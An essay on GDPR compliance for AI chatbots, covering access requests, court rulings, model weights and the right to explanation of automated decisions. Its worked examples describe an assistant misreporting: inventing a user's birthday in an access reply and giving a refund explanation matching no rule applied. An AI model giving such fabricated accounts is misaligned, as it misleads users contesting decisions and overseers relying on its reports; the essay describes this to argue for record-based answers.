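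The Commission's first concern was that connecting an agent to e-mail or direct messages gives it access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private information about a person. People who write to that person probably do not know about the agent or that it might process their data.

Several of the companies had planned to train their models on data taken from private messaging services through an agent or similar tool. The Data Protection Commission obtained clear commitments from them not to train on private communications. It said that such training seriously intrudes into the private space of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. It promised to work to hold the companies to these commitments and to take further regulatory action where necessary.

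Its second concern was special category data, the legal term for specially protected information such as health data. It warned that connecting agents to apps that hold such data creates significant risks. Its position here was less absolute, saying that companies may not train on these data "unless in full compliance with the GDPR". Several companies had committed not to train on them, and talks on this and other issues were continuing.

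The Commission also reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. Its statement covers only the use of personal data for training, and it will continue working with regulators elsewhere in Europe to examine other problems with agents.

The statement makes the sentence "We don't use it to train our models" in the calendar prompt more important for a company that builds an assistant. That sentence now matches what the Irish regulator expects for private communications, although the Commission did not mention calendars. The statement leaves open whether and how a company must inform people whose messages an agent reads just to answer a question. The advice about opting out doesn't help these people much, since they may not know which company's agent has read their e-mail.

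A company might argue that informing an account holder's correspondents is impossible. According to *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB Regulatory Insights from Taskforce Report*, a note by the law firm William Fry, the EDPB's taskforce on ChatGPT accepted that such an exemption can apply to data collected from the web, if the company meets its conditions. The argument is weaker for e-mail, because every message comes with the sender's address. But writing to every correspondent would mean collecting their addresses for a new purpose and would reveal that the account holder uses an assistant. Regulators have not settled which of these considerations matters more.

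The company probably can't pass the duty to its users by telling them to warn their contacts. William Fry reports that the taskforce did not allow a company to use its terms and conditions to make users responsible for the personal data in their chat inputs. The same reasoning seems to apply to the personal data in an inbox that the company has invited the user to connect.

The company can at least address these people on a public page:

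> People who use our assistant can let it read their calendar. If your name is in an event, the assistant can see it when it searches that calendar, and a copy stays in the user's chat until they delete the chat. We don't save facts about you to the user's memory or use them to train our models. You can ask about your data or object to its use by writing to our privacy team.

Few of the people concerned will find this page, so limiting what the assistant reads and stores protects them better. The example assistant can search event titles without opening the attached notes, and its software can keep calendar content out of saved memory.

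## Answering "What do you hold about me?"

A privacy notice gives everyone much the same information, but someone who makes an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR wants to know what the company holds about them in particular. A chatbot can take the request and present part of the reply, but the company's software has to collect the data.

The most detailed guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023). Its examples involve bookshops, banks and social networks, so applying it to a chatbot takes some interpretation. After national regulators jointly examined how organisations handle access requests, the EDPB (2025) reported that controllers were less aware of these guidelines and that some did not follow them. The regulators also saw good practice, including simple online request forms and self-service systems.

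### Recognising a request

People don't have to mention the GDPR, use a form or give a reason. According to the EDPB, they only need to say that they want to know what information the controller processes about them. "What do you hold about me?" is very close to that.

It is less certain that typing the question into a chat window counts as sending it to the company. The EDPB considers a request valid if it arrives through any channel the company provides, even if the company prefers another. But a company that offers a suitable channel may ignore requests sent to one that is clearly not meant for them. In one example, a fitness club member sends a request to an address posted on the changing-room wall for complaints about cleaning. A chatbot company could similarly argue that its chat window is not meant for such requests.

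In a closer comparison from the guidelines, though, a bank customer may write to their usual account manager, and the bank should then make all reasonable efforts to pass the request on. The EDPB's *Right of access* (2025), a short summary of the guidelines, likewise states that companies should redirect requests that reach a person's usual point of contact. The chatbot is the only part of the company most users ever deal with, so a company would be unwise to rely on the changing-room example.

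The time limit for responding starts when the request reaches an official channel, even if nobody at the company notices it. If the chat is such a channel and the model replies with a friendly list, the company may have a deadline that nobody is tracking.

The software should therefore check messages for possible requests and accept some false alarms. A false alarm only gives the user an offer they didn't need. "What did I tell you about my trip?" needs an ordinary answer, while "Send me everything you've got on me" is plainly an access request. "Who has seen my chats?" is a narrower one, and the company can limit its reply to that point. When the wording is unclear, the assistant can ask:

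> Do you want a quick list here, or a full copy of everything we hold about you?

If the user leaves without answering, the EDPB expects the company to act on the original wording. The example company can do this with little effort by preparing the copy and putting a notice in the user's account.

A company that holds a lot of data may also ask the person to narrow the request. It must then describe the processing that could concern them, especially any they might not expect, and if they still want everything, it must provide everything. The EDPB also considers it good practice to confirm the dates in writing:

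> We received your request on 7 December 2026. We will send your copy by 7 January 2027 at the latest.

### Checking who is asking

For an online account, logging in is normally enough proof of identity. The EDPB considers it disproportionate to demand a copy of an identity document from someone the company has already authenticated. How much more checking is reasonable depends on the data and on the harm if the wrong person gets them.

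The example user's copy contains two health memories and every chat, and someone else could request it from an unlocked laptop. Asking for the password again before the download or sending a one-time code to the user's phone seems proportionate. The EDPB accepts such a code in its example of a customer who requests her data from an electricity company's helpline. The assistant should not ask security questions in the chat, since the answers would end up in the transcript.

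Some people use chatbots without an account. The EDPB discusses an advertising company that recognises visitors by a cookie, a small file in their browser. If a visitor makes a request through the company's website, the company should use the same cookie to find their data. A chatbot company that uses a cookie to reopen a visitor's earlier chats is in much the same position, so it can hardly claim not to know whose chats they are.

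### Searching every store

The company must search all its IT systems, any paper files that the GDPR covers, and its processors' systems. The search terms have to match the way each store organises its data. In the example company, saved memories are organised by account number, the payment firm's records by customer number, and the safety-review log by conversation. Searching only for the user's e-mail address could miss the log.

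Unless the person asks for less, the reply covers all their personal data. The EDPB includes data a company observes, such as activity logs, and data it infers, such as personalisation results. The copy should therefore include memories the software wrote as well as messages the user typed. Unlike current UK law, the EDPB's guidelines make no general exception for requests that take a lot of work.

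The reply should reflect the data as they were when the request arrived. If a background process keeps rewriting the user's memory summary, the version in January may differ from the one the user asked about in December. The software should therefore save a snapshot as soon as it recognises the request, and the reply should state the snapshot's date. A snapshot also preserves data that would otherwise expire while the request waited in a queue, such as the temporary chats that Google deletes after 72 hours.

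The company must send the data without cleaning them up first. The EDPB wants people to receive even inaccurate or unlawfully stored data, so that they can find out what went wrong. If a memory wrongly describes the user as diabetic, the company shows the user that memory and then corrects it. If a deleted memory survives in a backup, the company should say so and provide the memory where technically feasible.

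Two studies of ChatGPT's older memory list suggest that users need the full list of entries. Zaman and Hoque studied 7,051 entries from 766 people and found that people rarely ask ChatGPT to remember things. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, and collected their ChatGPT exports in February 2026. They searched the message before each entry for commands in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. In their own tests, ChatGPT did not always show its "memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an access reply may be the first place a user sees an entry.

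Dash and colleagues recruited 80 participants through Prolific, another recruitment site. Each had had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, and 65 had memory entries. The researchers reconstructed these entries by searching the exported chats for messages from the tool that writes to memory, so the results may include entries that ChatGPT later changed or deleted.

Dash and colleagues report personal data in 28% of entries and special category data in 7%. But 91% of participants had at least one entry with personal data, and 54% had at least one with special category data.

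Two of the researchers also labelled a sample of 100 entries. They agreed with each other 88% of the time, but on average they agreed with GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that labelled the full set, only 74% of the time. A company that used such a model to decide which memories count as personal data would probably leave some out of the copy, so it should export every memory.

The studies differ much more on health. Zaman and Hoque found health information in 41% of entries, while the figures from Dash and colleagues work out to about 4%. Much of the gap comes from definitions, because most of the entries Zaman and Hoque counted as health information contained details such as age or occupation that a user had given as background to a health question. Zaman and Hoque's labelling model also rated 5,760 of the 7,051 entries as posing no privacy risk, so at least 1,608 of the 2,899 health entries received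 that rating. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT stores a diagnosis or symptom.

### What the courts require

Three 2023 rulings by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) determine much of what the reply must contain. The EDPB adopted the final guidelines in March of that year, before two of the rulings, so the guidelines' treatment of copies and logs should be read alongside those two.

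In case C-487/21, a man asked the credit-information agency CRIF for copies of documents containing his data. CRIF sent him a summarised list, according to Covington's *CJUE clarifies the right to obtain a copy of personal data* (2023). The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-487/21* (2023) entitles people to a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their data. The company must provide extracts from documents or databases, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

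A model's paraphrase can easily fail this standard. Suppose a stored memory reads "User had back pain after moving house in March 2025", and the assistant tells the user "You have back pain". The paraphrase presents an old complaint as a current condition, and the user can't tell whether the stored entry contains the same mistake. The copy needs the exact text and its date. It may also need the message that led to the entry, because the user may otherwise be unable to judge whether the entry reflects what they meant.

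**Named recipients.** As the EDPB explains in relation to Case C-154/21, which concerned the Austrian postal company, people can choose to learn who received their data or only what kinds of organisation did. If they don't choose the categories, the company must name the recipients unless it can't identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In those cases, it can give categories instead. "Payment providers" may be acceptable in a privacy notice, but the chatbot's reply has to name the firm that processed this user's card.

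The EDPB applies similar reasoning to the other Article 15 details. A company can reuse sentences from its privacy notice only if they are up to date and apply to the person asking. For instance, a hotel should not tell a guest who paid in cash that it processes their card details.

**Dates and purposes of consultations.** The third ruling, the CJEU's *Case C-579/21* (2023), concerns a Finnish bank's records of who had consulted a customer's data. SCL's *CJEU says individuals have the right to know when and why* (2023) reports that an employee who was also a customer learnt in 2014 that colleagues had looked at his data several times. In May 2018, four days after the GDPR began to apply, he asked who had looked, when and why.

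He won access to the dates and purposes of the consultations but, as Mondaq's *EU Court of Justice on the right of access for data subjects* reports, not to the employees' names. The CJEU held that the right covers even consultations from before the GDPR applied, as long as the request came afterwards. JD Supra's *CJEU confirms broad right of access* notes that the court drew on its rulings about copies and recipients.

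If an employee of the example company opens a chat for a safety review, the user can clearly learn when and why. The judgment is less clear about software that loads memories into a conversation. The GDPR's definition of processing includes consultation and does not distinguish between people and software. A company could reply that the case was about employees looking at a customer's file, whereas a chatbot reads data thousands of times in normal operation. But the example company already logs each read and its purpose, so including the log is easier than defending a refusal.

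### Other people's data

The right to a copy must not harm the rights and freedoms of others. The EDPB asks companies to identify the harm in the specific case, try to reduce it, and only then decide whose rights prevail. They should normally hide the sensitive part and send the rest. In one example, a customer who asks for the recording of their call with a shop receives all of it, including the agent's voice, because the call was professional and the agent is hard to identify.

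Most of the information a user's chats contain about other people comes from the user, so removing a friend's name from a message the user typed would rarely protect the friend. Calendar entries need more care when colleagues share them, but the example assistant has copied only events the user could already open.

The safety-review log resembles another of the EDPB's examples, in which a gaming platform restricts a player's account for cheating. The platform should give the player the information that led to the restriction, such as the date and time of the cheating, but need not reveal how its detection software works if that is a trade secret. The example company can likewise give the user the flagged messages, the category, the score and the outcome while withholding its detection rules and the reviewer's name. It must tell the user what it withheld and why, and that they can complain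 to a regulator or go to court.

A request is harder to answer when it comes from someone who appears only in other people's chats. According to the EDPB, the search should include records about third parties that are likely to contain the requester's data, but search functions can threaten people's privacy. Searching every user's chats for "Anna Schmidt" would open many private conversations and find many people with the same name. The company could start by asking for a detail that narrows the search, such as an e-mail address.

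### Delivering the copy and keeping proof

An on-screen answer is not enough by itself, because the EDPB wants people who request their data electronically to be able to download a copy in a commonly used format and return to it later. It accepts a "Download your personal data" button in a social media account. But a self-service tool must never limit what people receive. If the tool omits billing data, for example, the company has to send that data another way. It must also answer requests that people make outside the tool.

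The company should not make people collect their data from several places. A reply such as "Your memories are in Settings, your payments are in Billing and your events are in your calendar app" helps people find their way around the product, but it is a poor answer to an access request. If the data would be hard to understand when presented all at once, the company can divide them into layers. In the EDPB's example of a video service, one button downloads recent history and account details, and another downloads technical logs and older records. Someone who chooses both must get both without making a second request.

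Large companies have often fallen short of these standards. In *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses*, Pöhn and Gruschka (2025) examined data exports from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp, and found that no service met every requirement. Two people who had used most of the services for years requested their own data, and the researchers compared exports from November 2018 and November 2023.

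Microsoft's reply was incomplete. Some of its authentication codes never arrived, and the one export it delivered lacked basic account data. Amazon's 2018 reply was also incomplete, as it lacked 44 files that appeared in its 2023 exports and contained data from 2018 or earlier. One Amazon export was also hard to navigate, with 15,906 files in 212 folders and no start page. WhatsApp sent a handful of web pages that were easy to read.

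Two users are too few to show how often such faults occur, and the study did not cover chatbots. Its most useful point is that Pöhn and Gruschka could sometimes prove that data were missing but never that a reply was complete, because only the company can see all its records.

The company has one month to reply, and should reply sooner if it can. It can take up to two months longer if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. A company with an automated export can seldom justify an extension. The first copy is free. The EDPB would not normally consider a request every three months excessive for a social network, where data change often. Data in a chatbot with saved memory probably change at least as often.

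To show later that it complied, the company should record:

- the request and the time it arrived
- the identity check
- each store it searched, and whether the search worked
- anything it withheld, and why
- when it made the copy available and when the user downloaded it.

It can keep a hash, a short code computed from the file, instead of another full copy. It can then use the hash to check whether a file someone presents later is the one it delivered.

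### The example user's 20 items

Suppose the example user types "What do you hold about me?" and the model answers unaided:

> Here's everything I have on you. You like short answers and spicy food. You're a surveyor, you cycle to work and you own an electric car. You have a daughter at primary school and a dog called Biscuit. You play the cello, follow cricket and are learning Italian. You're redoing your kitchen and planning a trip to Porto. You have back pain and get migraines. Your birthday is 12 May.

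The reply includes all 14 saved memories. It leaves out the other six items, including the user's city, even though the city was in the model's context. The reply also gives a birthday, but the company has no record of one, so the model made it up.

With a records service, the assistant can instead reply:

> On 7 December 2026 at 10:14, we held 20 items about you: 14 saved memories (2 about health), your city, your calendar connection, your chat history, your e-mail address, a payment record and a safety-review log. You can download the full copy in Privacy settings after re-entering your password. It includes how we use each item and a log of when we read your data. We removed a reviewer's name from the safety-review log. The copy does not cover our trained model, and you can read why here.

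This message is less personal, and it doesn't reveal the user's migraines to anyone looking over their shoulder. The download contains the data.

| What the company holds | Items | Unaided reply | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | 14 | All 14, reworded | Exact text and date of each, with a link to the original message |
| City | 1 | Missing | The city and the time of the estimate |
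| Calendar connection | 1 | Missing | Connection date, permissions, and a list of events copied into chats |
| Chat history | 1 | Missing | Every stored message, with its date |
| E-mail address | 1 | Missing | The address |
| Payment record | 1 | Missing | Dates, amounts and stored card details |
| Safety-review log | 1 | Missing | Flagged messages, date, category, score and outcome |
| Birthday | 0 | Invented | Nothing, because there was no record |

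The company also stores the unaided reply in the chat history, so it now holds an invented birthday for this user. A background process that builds memories from old chats could save that birthday as a fact. If the user makes another request in January, the company will have to include the false date in the copy.

The download must also include the Article 15 details for this user. The names and dates below are invented, like the rest of the example. Example Hosting stores all the data, so the table lists only other recipients.

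| Item | Purpose | Source | Other recipients | Kept until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Personalise replies | Our software, from your chats | None | You delete them |
| City | Give local results | Estimated from your internet address | None | Your next session replaces it |
| Calendar connection | Answer your requests | You | Example Calendar, which receives our searches | You disconnect it; copied events stay in your chats |
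| Chat history | Answer you and find earlier chats | You, the assistant and your calendar | None | You delete it |
| E-mail address | Log you in and send notices | You | Example Mail | You close your account |
| Payment record | Bill you and keep accounts | You and Example Payments | Example Payments | 31 December 2033 |
| Safety-review log | Check for misuse | An automatic flag and one employee's review | None | 14 October 2028 |

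A short text below the table can cover the user's rights, how to complain to a regulator, any transfers outside the EU, and any automated decisions. The EDPB also recommends giving the legal basis for each use, because some rights, such as the right to object, depend on it.

### Personal data in the trained model

The copy does not cover the model's weights, and regulators and researchers disagree about whether weights contain personal data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (Nolte, Finck and Meding, 2025) reports that the data-protection authorities in Hamburg and Denmark hold that weights do not contain personal data. They argue that training turns text into abstract mathematical representations and probabilities. On this view, a model resembles a statistical report, which is not personal data even though its figures come from individual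 people.

Nolte and colleagues reject this. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. They argue that the format in which data is stored makes no legal difference, since a digital photograph of an identifiable person is personal data even though nobody can recognise a face in the file's code. In their view, if someone can extract a person's data from a model by reasonable means, the model itself is personal data and the right of access extends to it.

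The comparison with a statistical report fails when a model reproduces a private person's address, because nobody could recover an address from a table of averages. But extracting one person's data does not prove that the model holds data about someone else. To illustrate memorisation, Nolte and colleagues had the model GPT-J complete a sentence about the surname of the US president, and it answered "Trump". They chose a public figure to avoid exposing anyone, and say that their argument applies to any personal data. They report that models are more likely to memorise text that appears often, so a president's surname is much easier to memorise than a single web page about the example user. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models calls for a case-by-case assessment, which fits this evidence better than a general rule that models do or do not hold personal data.

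The dispute has already led to complaints that OpenAI failed to ensure personal data were accurate, comply with access and correction requests, and be transparent about its sources. Nolte and colleagues cite the privacy group noyb for these complaints.

For an access request, the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, because under either one a company can't print a list of one person's data from the weights. If it still has the training files, though, it can search them for the person's name or e-mail address, since they are ordinary text. The GDPR also lets a company decline if it can show that it can't identify the person's data, but the person may then supply more information. The EDPB gives the example of someone who asks for security-camera footage and provides the day and time. Similarly, a person could send the company a question that makes the model produce their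 address. The company could then reproduce the answer and would find it hard to claim that it can't identify the data.

Asking the model about a person is not a reliable way to search for their data. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) report that Binns, an Oxford professor, found a website quoting him as a Cambridge professor. He did not recall ever speaking to anyone from the website, and they assume, without proof, that a language model made up the quotation. A company that entered his name into its model and sent him the result could be presenting newly invented claims as stored data.

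Correcting the model is also difficult. Binns and Edwards think the rights to erasure and correction could offer people some protection, but say researchers are still working out whether companies have the technical means to comply. When Nolte and colleagues edited the president's name in GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to the test question but the old one to a related question.

A chatbot should therefore not say "My training data contains nothing about you", which it can't check, or "I have deleted you from my model". The example assistant can show this fixed text:

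> Your copy does not include data from our trained model. We trained it on text that may mention you, and we can't search the model for one person. It can produce true or false statements about you. If you have seen one, you can send us the question and the answer, and our privacy team will investigate.

For some people, the company can search its training files and replace the "may" in this text with facts. If it finds three web pages that mention the user, the reply should identify those pages and include the relevant passages.

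## Answering "Why did you do that?"

A copy of a user's data shows what a company holds, but doesn't explain why the assistant picked a particular café or refused a refund. Users may ask about either decision with "Why did you do that?", which can mean at least three things.

| What the user may want to know | Does the law require an answer? | Can the company answer from its records? |
|---|---|---|
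| Which of my data did you use? | Yes | Yes, from the access log |
| Which rule or criterion did you apply? | Yes, for automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, if ordinary software applied a written rule |
| What inside the model produced these words? | Not as such | No |

When an assistant suggests a café, the company can list the data the assistant read. It probably can't name the rule behind the choice, because nobody wrote one. The law doesn't require a rule for a suggestion the user is free to ignore. A refused refund is different because the user loses money and may want to challenge the result.

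### When the law requires an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts some automated decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21), the CJEU (2023) set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU reads Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. A company may make a decision covered by the article only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can have a human step in, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

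Article 15(1)(h) requires this information "at least in those cases". *Transparency towards Stakeholders* notes that this wording may extend the duty to some processing outside Article 22, although on a narrower reading it only means that companies can volunteer more information.

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

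The CJEU did not accept that this put SCHUFA outside Article 22. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it.

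A chatbot company could create the same gap by buying a fraud score from a supplier. If the assistant receives only "risk: high" and refuses a refund, it can't explain the score, and the supplier may owe the user an explanation. Adding an employee who approves nearly every refusal might not help, because the recommendation the employee follows could itself count as the decision.

### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

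For years, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions gave anyone a right to have a particular decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that the provisions did not. The phrase "obtain an explanation" appears in Recital 71, which isn't binding, but not in Article 22's list of safeguards.

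Wachter and colleagues' other main argument concerned timing. Articles 13 and 14 require the privacy notice to include "meaningful information about the logic involved". The notice is given before any decision exists, so this information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so they concluded that it requires the same general description, which they called a right to be informed.

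In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles replied that the information had to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who is usually not an expert, and useful enough for that person to exercise their rights. Someone can't contest a decision effectively without knowing why it went against them. They also doubted that explaining a system and explaining its decisions are separate tasks, since a person who knows how a predictable system works and what inputs it received can figure out why it gave a certain result.

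By 2025, most academics and data-protection authorities accepted a right to an explanation based on Article 15, according to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*. The CJEU then confirmed it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), finding "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated mechanism works and the result it reached.

On this central question, the court's position is close to Selbst and Powles's. Like them, it reasoned from what people need to contest a decision, and it used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15 without treating the recital as a rule. It agreed with Wachter and colleagues that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together, but did not conclude that a general description is enough.

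Wachter and colleagues also warned that the conditions in Article 22 would exclude many decisions. SCHUFA has since broadened what counts as a decision, but the warning still applies to most of what a chatbot does. The 2025 ruling gives the example user no right to an explanation about the café.

### The test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

A mobile operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which found her creditworthiness insufficient. The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment, but the agency argued that trade secrecy excused it from saying more than it already had.

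In 2019, a court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The agency provided nothing further after the judgment became final, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce it.

CK went back to court. The information the agency had given her, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear indications that the agency's account was untrue, and asked the CJEU what CK was entitled to.

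According to the CJEU, the agency must explain to CK "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. If the actual profiling produced a different result from the one the agency told her about, it must explain the difference.

The explanation must also meet the same Article 12(1) standard as a privacy notice. The Vienna court's expert had wanted the agency to disclose its mathematical formula, but the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must still explain its system even if it is complicated, and for profiling like CK's, the CJEU suggested that a court could accept an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

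A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a national law, such as Austria's, to exclude access to trade secrets as a rule. So if a refund rule is in a confidential system prompt, "I can't discuss our internal policies" is not an adequate answer from the assistant.

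### The AI Act and the UK rules

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system. The article, as reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes systems used in recruitment, education and access to essential services, but not those used for ordinary refund decisions. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

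Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. It can therefore help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejects after reading an AI system's assessment. However, the deployer has to explain only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* regards this as a narrower duty than explaining the logic, and an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right "lingers in the shadow" of its GDPR equivalent. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, is more demanding and insists that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

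Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date given in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual from the Austrian Sozialministerium, tells readers to expect the right from that day. But the manual predates the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law separate from the pending GDPR reform.

The new law, as published on EUR-Lex, leaves Article 86 unchanged but postpones the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rules that classify systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A deployer can therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk yet, so Article 86 applies to none of them.

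The deployer's position is also supported by a provision that the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. The later date seems the better reading, but the law doesn't state it. A company that uses a recruitment chatbot would be sensible to record its decisions now, because it can't reconstruct the records later.

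In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies may now generally make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, but they must inform people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Decisions that use special category data remain much more restricted. CJEU judgments from 2023 and 2025 do not bind UK courts, although the courts may take them into account.

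The ICO warns that inaccurate information in an AI agent's memory could affect many decisions, and that an agent might infer sensitive facts and use them even when its task doesn't call for them. Both risks are good reasons to keep saved memories out of refund decisions.

### A refused refund

Suppose a variant of the example assistant handles refunds. The user paid €120 for an annual plan on 4 November 2026 and asks for the money back on 9 December. The company's software applies a written rule and refuses without any employee being involved.

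Refusing the refund may well be a decision under Article 22. If the contract or consumer law gives the user a right to the money, the refusal has a legal effect. The case is weaker if refunds are a favour. The sum is small, but CK's contract would have cost the same over a year. However, the CJEU assumed in that case that Article 22 applied, and it did not set a minimum amount. An explanation is easy for the company to give here, so it can give one without deciding whether Article 22 applies.

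The software passes only "refund: denied" to the model. When the user asks why, the model replies:

> I'm sorry, but I can't refund this. Refunds aren't available after substantial use, and you've used the assistant quite a lot since you paid, including to plan your trip to Porto.

The company's record of the decision is very different.

| | Decision record | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Refund if the customer asks within 30 days of paying and has used the assistant on no more than 10 days | No refund after "substantial use" |
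| Time since payment | 35 days, over the limit | Not mentioned |
| Use since payment | 6 days, within the limit | "Quite a lot", given as the reason |
| Saved memories | Not used | The trip to Porto |

The model's reply is concise and easy to understand, so it meets the CJEU's requirements on form. But it fails the most important requirement because it describes a procedure that nobody applied. Similarly, CK received a tidy account of her credit standing that didn't match the profiling behind the refusal.

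When explaining an answer, models often leave out what influenced it, but here the model had no part in the decision. It received only the result and generated a plausible reason for it.

The invented reason also makes the user less likely to challenge the decision successfully. Suppose they had first asked for the refund by e-mail on 2 December, 28 days after paying, and nobody answered. Pointing to that e-mail would probably win them the refund. But after reading the model's explanation, they would instead argue that they had hardly used the assistant, which the company's records already show.

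The software can compose a better answer from the decision record:

> Our software refused this refund automatically. We refund annual plans if you ask within 30 days of paying and have used the assistant on no more than 10 days. You paid on 4 November and asked on 9 December, which is 35 days. You had used the assistant on 6 days, which is within the limit. If you had asked by 4 December, you would have received the refund. We did not use your saved memories or calendar. If a date is wrong or you disagree, you can ask for a person to review the decision.

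This answer states the rule, the data and what would have changed the result. The offer of a review means little unless the reviewer has the authority to approve the refund.

To answer this way, the company has to save the inputs, the rule version and the result when it makes the decision. If the limit changes to 45 days in January, an answer based on the new rule would make the December refusal look like a mistake. The raw record is useful as evidence, but sending it to the user would repeat the error of describing every step.

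### When the model makes the decision

If the company instead tells the model to "approve refunds where fair" and lets it decide, there is no written rule to quote. The company can record the instruction, the data in the context and the model version, but these don't show how the model weighed the data. The law doesn't normally ask what happens inside the model, but in this case the criterion that the company has to explain is there. The model's stated reasons are only a self-report, even if it wrote them before its answer.

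Varying the data, as the CJEU suggested, partly solves the problem. The company can run the same case many times, changing one fact at a time, and count the refusals. Suppose the model refuses the original request in 94 of 100 runs. It refuses in 20 when the company moves the payment to 10 days before the request, and in 58 when the company restores the payment date and removes the two health memories.

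The drop from 94 to 20 lets the company tell the user, simply and truthfully, that the time since payment mattered a great deal. The drop from 94 to 58 is more serious, because the model has apparently been using health data to refuse refunds. Article 22(4) allows this only under strict conditions, such as explicit consent for that purpose, and consent to personalised replies would hardly cover it. Since a clearer explanation won't make this use lawful, the company must stop using the model this way and review the decision.

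Reruns show what the model tends to do, but they can't prove what determined the outcome in the one run that affected the user. Changing facts one at a time may also miss effects that depend on a combination of facts. The company also needs the same model version, which a supplier may withdraw. For refunds, a written rule that ordinary software applies is easier to explain and much easier to defend.

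### Whether conversation helps people understand

A good argument for explaining decisions in dialogue is that people can ask about what they want to know, whereas the writer of a fixed explanation has to guess. One customer may need only the deadline, another may want to know whether their migraines counted against them, and a third may not understand what a "day of use" means.

An experiment in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) supports this. The researchers gave 120 people explanations of how an image-recognition system had classified pictures. Half then discussed the explanations with a human expert, while the others read the material on their own. Discussion significantly improved people's understanding, measured by both tests and self-ratings, and increased their trust, while reading alone did neither. But the expert knew the explanation methods well, whereas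 a model given only "refund: denied" is much less able to explain the decision.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) studied a setting closer to a chatbot. Participants judged loan applications with advice from an AI system. Some could explore explanations of the advice on a dashboard, and others could ask about them in a conversation. Those who used the conversation showed better understanding and higher trust than those who used the dashboard. However, both groups relied too heavily on the system, following its advice even when it was wrong. A version powered by a large language model made this over-reliance worse.

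Conversation raised both understanding and reliance. He and colleagues suggest that explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, the feeling that they understood something better than they did. Their participants were deciding about other people's loans, so the result doesn't transfer directly to someone whose own refund a company has refused. That person has more reason to object, but could make the equivalent mistake of accepting a wrongful refusal because the explanation sounded reasonable.

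Other experiments suggest this danger is real. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested a nutrition recommender with explanations that contained no real information. People seemed to trust it about as much as they did with real explanations, although the study had only 30 participants. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations made them rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

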